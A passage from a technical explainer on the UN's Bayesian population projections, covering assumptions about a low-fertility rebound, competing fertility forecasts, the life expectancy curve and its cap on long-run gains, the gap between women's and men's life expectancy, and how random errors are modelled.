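The average has since fallen to about that limit. In the 2024 revision, the mean TFR projected for 2100 from the 39 Phase III countries is 1.62, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.33 to 1.85. The model still caps the world mean at 2.1 and keeps every simulated TFR at or above 0.5. If a country at 1.4 moves towards 1.62 instead of 2.1, and ρ is still 0.906, its expected TFR after fifty years is 1.54 rather than 1.84. If replacement fertility is 2.1, each generation is about 27 per cent smaller than the one before at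 a TFR of 1.54, compared with 12 per cent at 1.84.

The UN no longer projects that fertility will return to replacement level, although critics sometimes write as if it did. It assumes a "slight rebound" instead. Among populations that have already peaked, 24 have fewer than 1.4 births per woman. The UN Population Division puts the chance that they return to 2.1 within 30 years at 0.1 per cent or less for China and South Korea, and at no more than 1.5 per cent for any of them.

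The Division gives two reasons for this. Fertility has risen from low levels in many countries in Europe and East Asia, and the medium projection assumes that people will gradually gain the social and economic opportunities to have the children they intend to have. The Division thinks unequal housework, weak family support and the difficulty of combining work with children now prevent some couples from doing so. It accepts that fertility has not risen everywhere. Where fertility has long been low with no sign of an increase, it projects continued low fertility in the near future.

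### Learning only from countries that rebounded

The model uses a country's data to estimate Phase III only after the country's fertility has risen twice, so it uses none from South Korea, which has one of the lowest TFRs in the world. When South Korea's simulated fertility enters Phase III, its long-run level is therefore based on countries where fertility did rebound. This selection effect pushes the projections for the lowest-fertility countries upwards if they are less likely to recover than the countries that rebounded were.

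It can also exaggerate the recovery in the countries that qualify. Each country's first change is a rise by definition, so at least 20 of the 52 changes in the 2011 data had to be rises. Suppose that low fertility had no tendency to recover and moved up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.09 of a child every five years. The rises would then average 0.07 of a child. If the other 32 changes averaged zero, the mean of all 52 would still be a rise of 0.03. The 2011 model's expected rise for a country at 1.6 is 0.05, so selection alone could account for much of that rise.

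This bias weakens as the record grows, because a country stays in the data even if its fertility falls again. Falls after 2010 probably explain much of the drop in the average long-run level. Including countries where fertility has stayed very low without rebounding would address the bias, but the analyst would then need another way to tell whether a decline has ended or only paused, and the choice of method would affect the result.

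*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) uses a neural network instead of the UN's framework. For 44 populations with a TFR below 1.5 in 2023, it projects a modest average rise by 2038, with none returning to 1.5. The UN also projects a rise, but a larger one, with nine of the 44 returning to 1.5.

### Later births and fewer births

Part of the case for a rebound rests on the tempo effect, a temporary fall in the TFR when women postpone births. Suppose women have an average of 1.8 children each, and the average age at childbirth rises by 0.2 years every year. About a fifth of each year's births are then delayed to later years, which lowers the TFR to about 1.44. When the average age stops rising, the TFR returns to 1.8, although women have no more children than before.

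Low TFRs in rich countries partly reflected such postponement. In *New Cohort Fertility Forecasts for the Developed World*, Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng estimated cohort fertility in 37 developed countries. Cohort fertility is the number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives, and for women born in 1975 it averaged 1.8. Alkema and colleagues note that their autoregressive model, which moves low TFRs upwards, may capture some of the recovery that follows postponement.

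But a recovery of this kind raises the TFR only to the level of cohort fertility, which has also been falling. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found that cohort fertility has not risen again where it has become low. More women remain childless, and those who become mothers have fewer children. Geruso and Spears also argue that policies to encourage births can change annual figures a lot but have little effect on the number of children women eventually have. A rise in the TFR of the kind the UN's rule detects is therefore weak evidence that families are getting larger.

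Another argument for recovery linked it to development. In 2009 Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari reported that fertility tended to rise again in the most developed countries, and both early papers on the UN model cited this result in support of Phase III. In 2021 Hampton Gaddy repeated the analysis with about ten more years of data and found no relationship between development and rebounds. The UN now cites Gaddy's paper among those showing that a rise is not universal. In a 2026 commentary, Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois also find no support in the data for the idea that fertility rebounds as societies develop, according to IIASA, the research institute near Vienna where both work.

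### The low-fertility trap

In 2006, Lutz and colleagues proposed that low fertility can sustain itself. Fewer births today mean fewer potential mothers in the next generation. People who grow up among small families may want small families themselves. Young adults may also delay having children if they expect to live less well than their parents did. Only the last two mechanisms lower the TFR, which measures births per woman and so does not depend on the number of women.

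Joseph Chamie, a former director of the UN Population Division, writes in *The Country with the Lowest Fertility* (2025) that once fertility has fallen below replacement, and especially to 1.5 or less, it has stayed low. This pattern fits the trap hypothesis but does not prove it, because the UN's model also produces persistently low fertility if a country's long-run level is 1.5 and its fertility fluctuates around that. In a trap, the long-run level would itself decline the longer fertility stayed low. The model has no such feedback, because each simulated country keeps one value of μ for the rest of the century. Studies of how many children young people want, in countries where fertility has been low for a generation, are a more direct test than the TFR.

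Recent figures from South Korea show how hard it is to identify a recovery. The TFR rose slightly in 2024, but a commentary in The Japan Times (2025) noted that few experts saw this as a change in the long-term trend. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports a second annual rise, to around 0.8. The UN's rule requires two rises in five-year averages, so South Korea would need about a decade of higher fertility to enter Phase III. A country could qualify with a TFR of 1.0, which is less than half the level needed to replace a generation.

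Fertility in Singapore has fallen further below 1.5, the level at which the 2014 model had it settling. Aris gives a TFR of 1.24 a decade ago, 0.97 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025, despite large government payments to parents. A long-run level is not a forecast for any one year, but these figures are hard to reconcile with 1.5.

Many demographers appear not to expect a rebound. In a global survey that Brookings describes, most predicted that fertility in the most developed countries would decline slightly by 2050, either to around 1.6 children per woman or to 1.3 or below. The UN's average of 1.62 for 2100 is at the upper end of those predictions.

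### An earlier peak in world population

The most pessimistic recent forecast of fertility comes from two economists, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University. In August 2026, they wrote in *Terra Incognita* that humanity was probably already below replacement fertility. According to Aris, they expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN's medium projection peaks about thirty years later, at 10.3 billion.

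The economists fitted a single-factor model to fertility in 236 countries since 1950. The model splits each country's changes into a component shared by all countries and a trend specific to that country. The shared component peaked in 1978. They find that fertility is now falling because of the national trends, of which 219 are negative and none is levelling off. They write that most of the decline has taken place in poor and middle-income countries and among women with less money and schooling. Aris adds that 37 countries recently recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent.

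Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think it is too early to choose among housing costs, smartphones and changing social norms as explanations. Their own conjecture, which they call speculative and reached partly by ruling out other explanations, is "modernity itself". They argue that in a society built on large organisations and formal credentials, a third child is expensive and people give up little by having none, and that women's position at work has changed more than men's role at home. They also argue that because children come in whole numbers, a very small change can move a generation from 1.8 children to 1.3. The change is larger than they suggest, since half of all women would have to have one child fewer.

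Their argument against a return to replacement is stronger. They write that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1. Replacement level is a property of a population, and no couple has a reason to aim for it. This objection applied to the UN's 2011 model, in which every country drifted towards 2.1, but it is much weaker against the present version.

The economists and the UN are closer on the rebound than their two dates for the peak suggest. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that they do not know whether fertility will recover, but their best guess is a small rebound as postponement ends. They expect East Asia to remain near 1 child per woman, Latin America to be around 1.2, and northern Europe perhaps to hold near 1.5. They think only very religious societies are likely to sustain 1.8. They give no probabilities for these judgements, so nobody can check their calibration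 as one can with the UN's intervals.

Whether world fertility has already fallen below replacement level depends partly on the level used. The economists use about 2.20 for the world, because more girls die before adulthood in poor countries. The UN Population Division estimated world fertility at 2.25 in 2024, only 0.05 above that threshold, and projects that it will reach 2.1 in the late 2040s. A slightly lower estimate of current fertility is therefore enough to put the crossing many years earlier.

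The rebound in low-fertility countries explains little of the gap between the two peaks. In the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked, the UN projects about 11 million births in 2054, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.2 to 14.6 million. If births there fell steadily to the bottom of that interval instead, the shortfall would add up to some 42 million people over the thirty years to 2054, while the two peaks differ by 1.3 billion. Most of that difference must come from countries that still have many births, where the economists expect fertility to fall much faster than the UN does. The level at which low fertility settles matters far more after the peak, when it determines how fast the population shrinks.

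## The curve for rising life expectancy

The UN projects mortality in three steps. It first projects women's life expectancy at birth, using a curve much like the one for falling fertility. It then projects the gap between women's and men's life expectancy and subtracts it to get the figure for men. Finally, it converts both life expectancies into death rates at each age. For countries where life expectancy is already high, the projection for 2100 depends mainly on one parameter of the curve, and the UN limits that parameter by assumption.

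### Six parameters

Raftery, Chunn and colleagues (2013) set out the model in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projections of Life Expectancy for All Countries*. They developed it for men in 158 countries, and the UN now applies it to women. Life expectancy in the next period is

ℓ(t+1) = ℓ(t) + g(ℓ(t)) + ε(t+1)

Here ℓ(t) is current life expectancy, g is the expected gain at that level, and ε is a random distortion, which tends to be smaller where life expectancy is high. The model is a random walk with drift, because each period starts from the level just reached and adds the expected gain and the distortion. In the UN's model, low fertility returns towards a long-run level, but life expectancy has no such level. A country that loses two years of life expectancy in a war therefore recovers them only through the slightly larger gains that the curve usually gives at lower levels.

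The expected gain is again a double-logistic function:

g(ℓ) = k / (1 + exp[−(ln 81 / Δ2)(ℓ − Δ1 − Δ2/2)]) + (z − k) / (1 + exp[−(ln 81 / Δ4)(ℓ − Δ1 − Δ2 − Δ3 − Δ4/2)])

The first term describes how gains speed up as hygiene, nutrition and vaccination spread and fewer children die. The second term is negative and describes the later slowdown. By then most deaths are at older ages, from causes such as heart disease and cancer. Preventing one of these deaths adds fewer years of life than preventing a child's death.

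The UN demographers Castanheira, Pelletier and Ribeiro (2017) give median parameter values for Swiss women in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Bayesian Framework for Projecting Life Expectancy*. Gains in life expectancy are per five-year period.

| Parameter | What it controls | Swiss women |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | Life expectancy at which the speeding-up is 10 per cent complete | 21.0 |
| Δ2 | Range over which it goes from 10 to 90 per cent | 33.1 (from 21.0 to 54.0) |
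| Δ3 | Range between the speeding-up and the slowdown | 5.7 (from 54.0 to 59.8) |
| Δ4 | Range over which the slowdown goes from 10 to 90 per cent | 22.2 (from 59.8 to 82.0) |
| k | Approximate maximum gain | 2.78 years |
| z | Gain at very high life expectancy | 0.57 years |

At a life expectancy of 60, the exponent in the first term is −(4.39/33.05) × (60 − 20.98 − 16.53) = −2.99, and the term equals 2.65. The exponent in the second term is 2.15, and the term equals −0.23. The expected gain is therefore 2.42 years over five years, or almost half a year per calendar year. At 85, the first term is 2.78 and the second is −2.08, so the expected gain is 0.69 years, or 0.14 per calendar year. Other levels give:

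| Life expectancy | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected five-year gain (years) | 1.61 | 2.30 | 2.42 | 1.73 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

As in the fertility model, each country's parameters come from shared world distributions. Male life expectancy in Madagascar was 58.5 years in 2005–2010. Raftery and colleagues projected that it would reach 80.4 years by the end of the century, with an 80 per cent interval of 72.6 to 88.5.

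### The gain at very high life expectancy

Unlike the expected fall in fertility, which shrinks to zero at the end of the decline, the expected gain in life expectancy shrinks only to z, so the model has no upper limit to life expectancy. Once a country's life expectancy is well past 80, z determines nearly all of its further gains. Few populations have been at such levels long enough for z to be estimated from their data, so the modellers restrict its value in advance. In their 2014 account of the UN's method, Raftery and colleagues identify this restriction as the exception among otherwise very broad priors.

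The original limit on z was based on a 2002 study by the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel. They found that the highest national life expectancy for women in each year had risen by about three months per year for 160 years. For men, it rose by 1.11 years every five years. Raftery and colleagues reasoned that no single country would outpace a record that passes from one country to another, so they capped z at 1.15 years per five years, or 0.23 years per year.

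Since its 2012 revision, the UN has used a much lower cap, initially 0.13 years per year and 0.1326 in the 2024 revision. The UN Population Division chose 0.1326 so that the median long-run gain would be about 0.125 years per year, half the historical pace of record female life expectancy. It bases the 0.125 figure on the oldest age at which a woman dies each year in countries such as Sweden and Norway, which has risen by about 1.25 years per decade since around 1970. The average length of life cannot rise faster than this maximum forever.

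The argument holds in the very long run, but it does not require a cap this low before 2100. Suppose the oldest woman to die in a year is 110 and life expectancy is 85. If the maximum rises by 0.125 years per year and the average by 0.25, the average will take 200 years to catch up. Researchers also disagree about the trend in the maximum. In *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits*, an interview from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2024), the biologist William Mair says maximum lifespan did not change between 1990 and 2019 in the long-lived countries of a recent study. According to *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, some researchers expect a fixed biological limit, while others point out that death rates among people in their 80s and 90s have fallen considerably.

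Past data cannot determine where to set the cap. When Castanheira and colleagues raised it from 0.65 to 1.15 years per five years, the model fitted the historical record about as well as before, with a mean error of 0.49 years instead of 0.51. But the higher cap raised projected life expectancy substantially for Japan and China from 2030 onwards, raised it less and later for India, and hardly changed it for Guinea.

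The table shows the size of the effect for the Swiss curve. It gives life expectancy after 75 years without random errors, with z varied and the other five parameters held fixed.

| Long-run gain per year | Starting from 60 | Starting from 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (Swiss estimate under the UN's cap) | 82.1 | 94.4 |
| 0.17 (average estimate for men in the 2013 study) | 83.9 | 98.2 |
| 0.25 (historical record for women) | 87.0 | 104.1 |

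For a country with a life expectancy of 85, projections using the lowest and highest values differ by almost ten years. The difference is about half as large for a country at 60, which spends most of the century on the steeper part of the curve. With the higher cap, Raftery and colleagues projected a life expectancy of 95.2 years for Japanese men in 2095–2100, up from 79.0 in 2005–2010.

### Are the gains slowing?

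Researchers questioned record life expectancy as a guide before the UN built its model. Raftery and colleagues cite two earlier studies. In 2009, Vallin and Meslé extended the series back to 1750 and found that the rise had slowed somewhat since 1960. In 2006, Bongaarts separated deaths due to ageing from those in childhood and those from causes such as accidents. He found that the part of life expectancy that depends on ageing had risen by only 0.15 years per year in low-mortality countries.

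In 2024 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* that radical life extension is implausible this century. According to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, they found that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of 6.5 years since 1990. That is 0.22 years per year over the 29 years to 2019, still well above the UN's long-run rate.

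Their estimate of future gains is lower. Death rates at ages 65 and over fell by 30.2 per cent between 1990 and 2019. The paper's abstract, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*, says the same improvement over the next three decades would add only about 2.5 years to life expectancy. That is 0.08 years per year, a third less than the UN assumes. However, the figure appears to leave out any improvement below age 65.

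*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions in 13 Western European countries from 1992 to 2019. Women's average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 72 days in the 1990s to 40 days in the 2010s. In the regions with the highest life expectancy, it fell from 56 days to 48 over the same period. The UN's long-run rate of 0.125 years per year, or about 46 days, is close to the recent gain in those leading regions.

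| Measure | Gain in years per calendar year |
|---|---|
| Record for women, 1840–2000 (Oeppen and Vaupel) | 0.25 |
| Record for women, 1960–2005 (Vallin and Meslé) | 0.23 |
| Longest-lived populations, 1990–2019 (Olshansky and colleagues) | 0.22 |
| Part that depends on ageing (Bongaarts) | 0.15 |
| Women in Western Europe's leading regions, 2010s (Bonnet and colleagues) | 0.13 |
| UN's long-run median | 0.125 |
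| Women in the average Western European region, 2010s (Bonnet and colleagues) | 0.11 |

In Europe, gains in life expectancy slowed most in the regions where it was lowest, the opposite of what would be expected if people were approaching a biological limit. In the bottom tenth of regions, women's life expectancy rose by 94 days per year in the 1990s and 39 in the 2010s. In the top tenth, the yearly gain fell from 60 days to 44. Bonnet and colleagues link the slowdown to ages 55 to 74, where the yearly decline in women's mortality slowed from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. They conclude that life expectancy has not reached its limit. However, gains in the top tenth held steadier partly because the leading regions were chosen afresh each year. Gains did slow in the regions that led in the 1990s.

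Studies of causes of death also suggest that specific problems, rather than an upper limit, slowed the rise in life expectancy. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* reports slower gains after 2011 in every country it covers except Norway, and slower progress against heart disease and cancer in many of them. *Slowdown in mortality improvements and trends in lifespan inequality across high-income countries* also reports slower progress against cardiovascular deaths. It cites early deaths from external causes as well, including "deaths of despair", which first became a major concern in the United States.

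These findings also fit the UN's curve poorly. On the curve, a population with a life expectancy of 80 gains faster than one at 85, but in the 2010s European regions with lower life expectancy gained slightly less than those with higher life expectancy. The Swiss curve also gives a gain of 51 days per year at a life expectancy of 85, more than women in the average region gained per year in that decade. A lower z would not correct this, because most of these regions are on the part of the curve where the slowdown parameters also affect the gains.

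*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) examines cohort life expectancy, the average lifespan of people born in a given year, in 23 rich countries. For women born between 1900 and 1938, the highest cohort life expectancy in any country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. Six forecasting methods gave a rise of 0.22 to 0.29 years for those born between 1939 and 2000. The UN's 2024 projections, one of the six, gave 0.23 years, half the earlier pace.

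Some of these methods had underestimated earlier cohorts, but for most methods the error was too small to explain the whole slowdown. In Switzerland, 54 per cent of the slowdown comes from ages under five, where the deaths of all these cohorts are already on record. Child mortality had become so low that it could fall little further. This is good evidence for the falling part of the UN's curve, but it doesn't help to determine z, which depends on future progress at old ages.

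### Corrections for individual countries

Even with the cap, UN analysts judge many of the model's results implausible. In the 2024 revision they found the projections too high for 56 countries and areas, including Brazil, Nigeria and Türkiye, and too low for 24, including Japan, Kenya and the Netherlands. Together these are about a third of the total. The analysts added upper limits on Δ3, Δ4, k and z for the first group and lower limits for the second, based on the experience of the leading countries in each region.

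Earlier revisions had fewer such corrections, 52 in 2015 and 14 in 2017. Castanheira and colleagues credit the drop between those two revisions to several changes in the model. One lowered the limit on the sum of the four Δs from 110 years to 86, so that the slowdown must be largely complete by the time life expectancy reaches 86. Before that change, the upper 95 per cent limits for women's life expectancy in 2095–2100 were 103.6 years in Senegal and 103.2 in Guinea, compared with 102.0 in Japan. In the 2017 revision Japan's limit was 100.8, and neither Senegal nor Guinea was among the top 30.

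Another change excluded every five-year period in which life expectancy fell or in which it rose by more than seven years. This raised the median projection for Cambodian women in 2100 by 1.4 years, from 86.5 to 87.9, but the Swiss one by only half a year. Cambodia's record begins in 1950 and Switzerland's in the 1870s, so a few unusual periods have more influence on Cambodia's curve. Leaving out all falls makes past progress look smoother than it was. The annual model of the 2024 revision excludes only rises and falls of more than five years.

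The UN wants to avoid projections in which countries that now lag behind lead the world by 2100. History only partly supports this concern. Raftery and colleagues counted how often one country overtook another between 1950 and 2005, and found it in 34 per cent of all pairs. Their model gave a probability of 24 per cent for the following 55 years, so it already projected less overtaking than in the past. However, the count does not measure how often countries move from the back to the very front, which is much rarer than overtaking a neighbour.

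### The gap between women and men

Projecting men and women separately could put men ahead of women in some simulated futures for no good reason. Raftery, Lalic and Gerland (2014) therefore proposed projecting the gap, in *Joint probabilistic projection of female and male life expectancy*. They start from women because women's life expectancy is more stable and better measured. For each five-year period, the expected gap is

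G(t) = −0.268 + 0.0056 E + 0.9533 G(t−1) + 0.0056 e(t) − 0.0851 max[e(t) − 75, 0]

Here e(t) is women's life expectancy now, and E is its value in 1950–1955. The last term applies only when e(t) is above 75, where it outweighs the positive effect of e(t). Suppose E was 60 and the previous gap was 6 years. The expected gap is then 6.2 years if women's life expectancy is now 70, and 5.8 years if it is 80.

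In countries with medium life expectancy, men are more likely than women to have dangerous jobs, smoke and drink, which widens the gap between women's and men's life expectancy. Later, the gap may narrow as the lives of the two sexes become more alike. This narrowing has happened mainly in rich countries, and the model assumes that other countries will follow once women's life expectancy passes 75. In Guatemala, the gap was 7.0 years in 2010 and had not begun to narrow, but the model projected 5.2 years for 2045–2050. Raftery and colleagues acknowledge that smoking patterns explain part of the narrowing in rich countries. If smoking takes a different course elsewhere, the gap may start to narrow at a different level of life expectancy, or not at all.

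Wars can suddenly widen the gap between female and male life expectancy. In Bosnia and Herzegovina it rose from 5.3 to 17.3 years in the early 1990s and fell back to 5.4 in the next five-year period. The model allows for such shocks by drawing its random errors from a t-distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. The UN keeps every simulated gap between −1 and 18 years.

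At the highest life expectancies there are too few data to estimate a trend in the gap between women and men, and if the gap kept narrowing, men would eventually live longer than women. The original model therefore set the expected change in the gap to zero once women's life expectancy passed 83. The UN later raised this threshold to 86. Data from Western Europe support a continued narrowing. In the average region studied by Bonnet and colleagues, life expectancy in the 2010s rose by 65 days per year for men and 40 for women, so the gap shrank by about 0.34 years over five years. With women's life expectancy at 83, a previous gap of 5 years and an E of 70, the equation gives a similar narrowing of 0.33 years.

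### HIV epidemics and the pandemic years

AIDS mainly kills young and middle-aged adults, and in some countries it reversed decades of gains in life expectancy. The ordinary curve cannot represent this, so the first versions of the model left out 38 countries with large epidemics. *Bayesian Projection of Life Expectancy Accounting for the HIV/AIDS Epidemic* (2016), by Godwin and Raftery, extends the model to account for HIV prevalence and the share of infected adults who receive antiretroviral treatment. The UN now applies this version to 60 countries and areas where at least 1 per cent of adult men or women had HIV at some time between 1980 and 2023.

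To project the epidemic, the UN Population Division assumes that prevalence declines exponentially by roughly 3 per cent per year, reaching about a tenth of its 2023 level by 2100. A country with 10 per cent of adults infected in 2023 would have about 4.5 per cent in 2050. It also assumes that treatment coverage rises to 90 per cent by 2050, or to 95 per cent where it was already above 85, and stays there. Because the projections use a single path for prevalence and for treatment coverage, their intervals probably understate the risk of a lasting setback in treatment.

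COVID-19 posed a different problem, because a random walk starts from the latest level. If the UN had started from a pandemic year, its projections would have carried most of the loss forward for decades. Instead, it assumes that life expectancy in every country was back on its pre-pandemic path in 2024. It also excludes the pandemic years when estimating the curves, although its methodology report lists these years as 2020 and 2021 in one passage and as 2020 to 2023 in another. For China, Libya, Palestine, Syria and Türkiye, where crises still depressed life expectancy in 2023, analysts added a gradual recovery over 2024 and 2025.

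The assumption that life expectancy returns to its pre-pandemic trend fits the evidence for many rich countries, but that trend was already weak. *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities in the UK, Germany* describes a widespread stall from about 2012 and a return to that stalled trend from 2022. The UN estimates its curves from data since 1950, so the stalled years carry little weight, and it projects faster progress for these countries than they made just before the pandemic.

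### Death rates by age

The cohort-component method needs a death rate for every age, and many sets of rates produce the same life expectancy but different future populations. If life expectancy rises by a year because fewer infants die, the country will later have more parents and more births, whereas if it rises because fewer people over 80 die, the country will have more pensioners but no additional births.

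For 25 countries with good records, the UN uses a modified form of the Lee–Carter method, a standard model from 1992:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) k(t)

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t. *Mortality and life expectancy forecast for (comparatively) high mortality countries* (Rabbi and Mazzuco, 2018) describes a(x) as the average logarithm of mortality at age x, k(t) as the overall level of mortality in year t, and b(x) as how strongly mortality at age x responds to changes in k(t). This k is unrelated to the k in the life expectancy curve. If b(x) is 0.02 at age 10 and 0.01 at age 70, a fall of 10 in k(t) lowers the death rate by 18 per cent at age 10 and 10 per cent at age 70.

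Forecasters usually extrapolate k(t) and calculate life expectancy from the resulting death rates. The UN instead chooses k(t) for each year so that the death rates reproduce the life expectancy it has already projected. It also lets b(x) change as mortality falls, so that the decline slows at young ages and speeds up at old ones.

Extrapolating death rates directly would not work for every country. The Lee–Carter method requires death rates by age for at least three dates. When Raftery and colleagues developed their model, only 89 of 230 countries and areas registered deaths well enough to measure such rates accurately. Even with adequate records, the method can fail where mortality has been erratic. Rabbi and Mazzuco tested it on nine countries in Central and Eastern Europe, and most versions forecast that life expectancy would fall below its current level in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.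 The UN's model did better than some of these versions, but its intervals were wide for several countries.

For 204 countries and areas, the UN starts from a recent age pattern of death rates and applies the improvements typical for each age and level of life expectancy. It then gradually blends the result into a model life table, a standard schedule of death rates for a given life expectancy. For eight small territories, such as Gibraltar and Liechtenstein, it uses model life tables throughout. The typical improvements come from countries with long, reliable records, which cover life expectancies only up to 75–80 years for men and 80–85 for women. Beyond these levels, the UN extends the trends in a straight line.

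## Random departures from the curves

The curves for fertility and life expectancy give the expected change in each period, and the UN's models add a random distortion to it. The width of a country's interval depends partly on how large these distortions are and whether they persist from one period to the next. The width of the interval for a region or the world also depends on whether distortions in different countries tend to go in the same direction.

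### The size of the distortions in fertility

Alkema and colleagues compared past changes in fertility with their fitted curves and found that the distortions varied most at a TFR of around 4 to 5 and had become smaller over time. The variation probably peaks there because expected falls are also largest in the middle of the decline. If a country's fertility falls a fifth faster than expected, the difference is 0.2 of a child where the expected fall is 1 child, but only 0.02 where the expected fall is 0.1.

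Ševčíková, Alkema and Raftery (2011), in *bayesTFR*, their paper on the software for these projections, give the standard deviation of the distortions as two straight lines that meet at a peak:

σ(f) = c × [σ0 − a(f − S)] if f is at or above S

σ(f) = c × [σ0 − b(S − f)] if f is below S

Here f is the current TFR and S is the TFR at which the standard deviation reaches its maximum, σ0. The standard deviation falls by a for each child above S and by b for each child below. The multiplier c can differ from 1 only in periods before 1975. All countries share the same S, σ0, a, b and c, which the model estimates within broad limits. For example, S can lie between 3.5 and 6.5 children, and c between 0.8 and 2.

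The table uses the illustrative values S = 4.5, σ0 = 0.30, a = 0.05, b = 0.08 and c = 1.4, which are not the UN's estimates.

| TFR | Calculation | Standard deviation since 1975 | Before 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.30 − 0.05 × 2.5 | 0.175 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 0.30 − 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.385 |
| 3 | 0.30 − 0.08 × 1.5 | 0.180 | 0.252 |
| 2 | 0.30 − 0.08 × 2.5 | 0.100 | 0.140 |

The multiplier c applies only when the model estimates the curves, because every projected period is later than 1975. If c is above 1, the erratic early decades count for less and do not inflate the standard deviation used for forecasts. Distortions in the period when a decline begins have their own mean and standard deviation, because Alkema and colleagues found that these distortions tended to be more positive, so that fertility fell less than the curve implied.

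The chance that the model produces a stalled decline depends on the size of the expected fall. On the example curve in the section on falling fertility, the expected fall at 5 children is 0.90. A distortion would have to exceed 3.3 standard deviations to cancel it, which happens about once in 2,000 periods. A country with the same shape of curve but a maximum fall of 0.4 has an expected fall of 0.36 at that level, and its fertility fails to fall in about one period in ten. The five-year model draws each distortion independently, so the chance of two such periods in a row is about 1 per cent. Long stalls are therefore rare in the simulations, even for countries with slow declines.

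### The effect of a constant standard deviation

If an analyst ignored the fertility level and used a standard deviation of 0.20 everywhere, every country's 80 per cent interval for the next five-year period would extend about 0.26 of a child on either side of the expected TFR, leaving aside uncertainty about the curve. If the true standard deviations were those in the table, this interval would contain the outcome 65 per cent of the time for a country at 5 children and 99 per cent of the time for a country at 2. With equal numbers of both kinds of country, the overall figure would be 82 per cent, so the model would appear well calibrated even though its intervals were too narrow at 5 children and too wide at 2.

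The intervals would remain too wide in low-fertility countries. In the 2011 version of the Phase III model, raising the standard deviation from 0.09 to 0.20 would widen the long-run 80 per cent interval from ±0.27 children to ±0.61, which is more than the half child that the UN adds or subtracts in its high and low variants.

The intervals that Alkema and colleagues published combine the distortions with uncertainty about each country's curve.

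| Country | TFR in 2005–2010 | Width of 80% interval, 2045–2050 | Width, 2095–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | 5.11 | 1.57 | 1.10 |
| India | 2.76 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Italy | 1.38 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Mozambique's interval narrows in the second half of the century, which is unusual for a forecast. In 2050, some of its simulated futures are still midway through the decline, while others have almost completed it. By 2100, most have reached low fertility, where distortions are small and the model pulls fertility towards its long-run level.

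### Larger errors where life expectancy is low

For life expectancy, Raftery and colleagues draw the distortion from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ω(ℓ), a smooth function of current life expectancy ℓ. Errors are larger where life expectancy is low, and ω has no peak in the middle, unlike the fertility formula. In countries with low life expectancy, more of the deaths are among children and young adults, so an epidemic or a bad harvest changes life expectancy more.

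Suppose, for illustration, that ω is 2 years at a life expectancy of 50, 1 year at 65 and half a year at 80. If the model instead used a constant value of 1 year, its 80 per cent interval for the next period would extend 1.3 years on either side of the central forecast in every country. That interval would contain the outcome 48 per cent of the time in a country with a life expectancy of 50 and 99 per cent of the time in a country with a life expectancy of 80.

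Over a century, this choice matters more for life expectancy than for fertility, because life expectancy has no long-run level to return to, so its errors accumulate. If ω stays at half a year, the errors of 15 five-year periods add up to a standard deviation of 0.5 × √15 = 1.9 years, and the 80 per cent interval extends 2.5 years either way. A constant ω of 1 year would double both figures.

A poor country's life expectancy becomes easier to forecast as it rises. If ω is 2 years over the first 25 years, 1 year over the next 25 and half a year over the last 25, the variances for the five-year periods add up to 5 × 4 + 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 26.25. The standard deviation after 75 years is 5.1 years, and about three quarters of the variance comes from the first 25. These figures exclude the uncertainty about the curve and the curve's slight tendency to correct past errors.

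The normal distribution used for women's life expectancy makes disasters very unlikely. Even with a standard deviation of 2 years, a shortfall of 8 years or more has a chance of about 1 in 30,000 in any one period. The model's intervals therefore cover ordinary setbacks but almost no catastrophes like Cambodia's in the 1970s. The model for the gap between women and men uses a t-distribution, which makes extreme values more likely.

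### Departures that last for several years

In the annual fertility model of Liu and colleagues, part of each departure from the curve carries over into the next year. If u(t) is the amount by which the actual fall in year t exceeds the expected fall, then

u(t+1) = φ u(t) + ε(t+1)

The new shock ε has the level-dependent standard deviation described above. The coefficient φ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for all countries. The table shows how persistence affects the accumulated error when φ is 0.7 and a single year's departure has a standard deviation of 0.05 of a child. The table leaves out the curve's response to the changed level of fertility.

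| Years ahead | Standard deviation if departures are independent | With φ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Departures that persist from year to year add up for several years before they fade, instead of partly cancelling out as independent ones would. An annual model that treated departures as independent could match the typical error for next year exactly and still give intervals little more than half as wide as they should be after five years.

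Liu and colleagues also reduced the lower limit on σ0 from 0.01 to 0.0045. They divided it by √5 because the sum of five independent annual shocks has √5 times the standard deviation of one. They left the upper limit at 0.6 because correlation between the shocks could make the appropriate value differ from this conversion.

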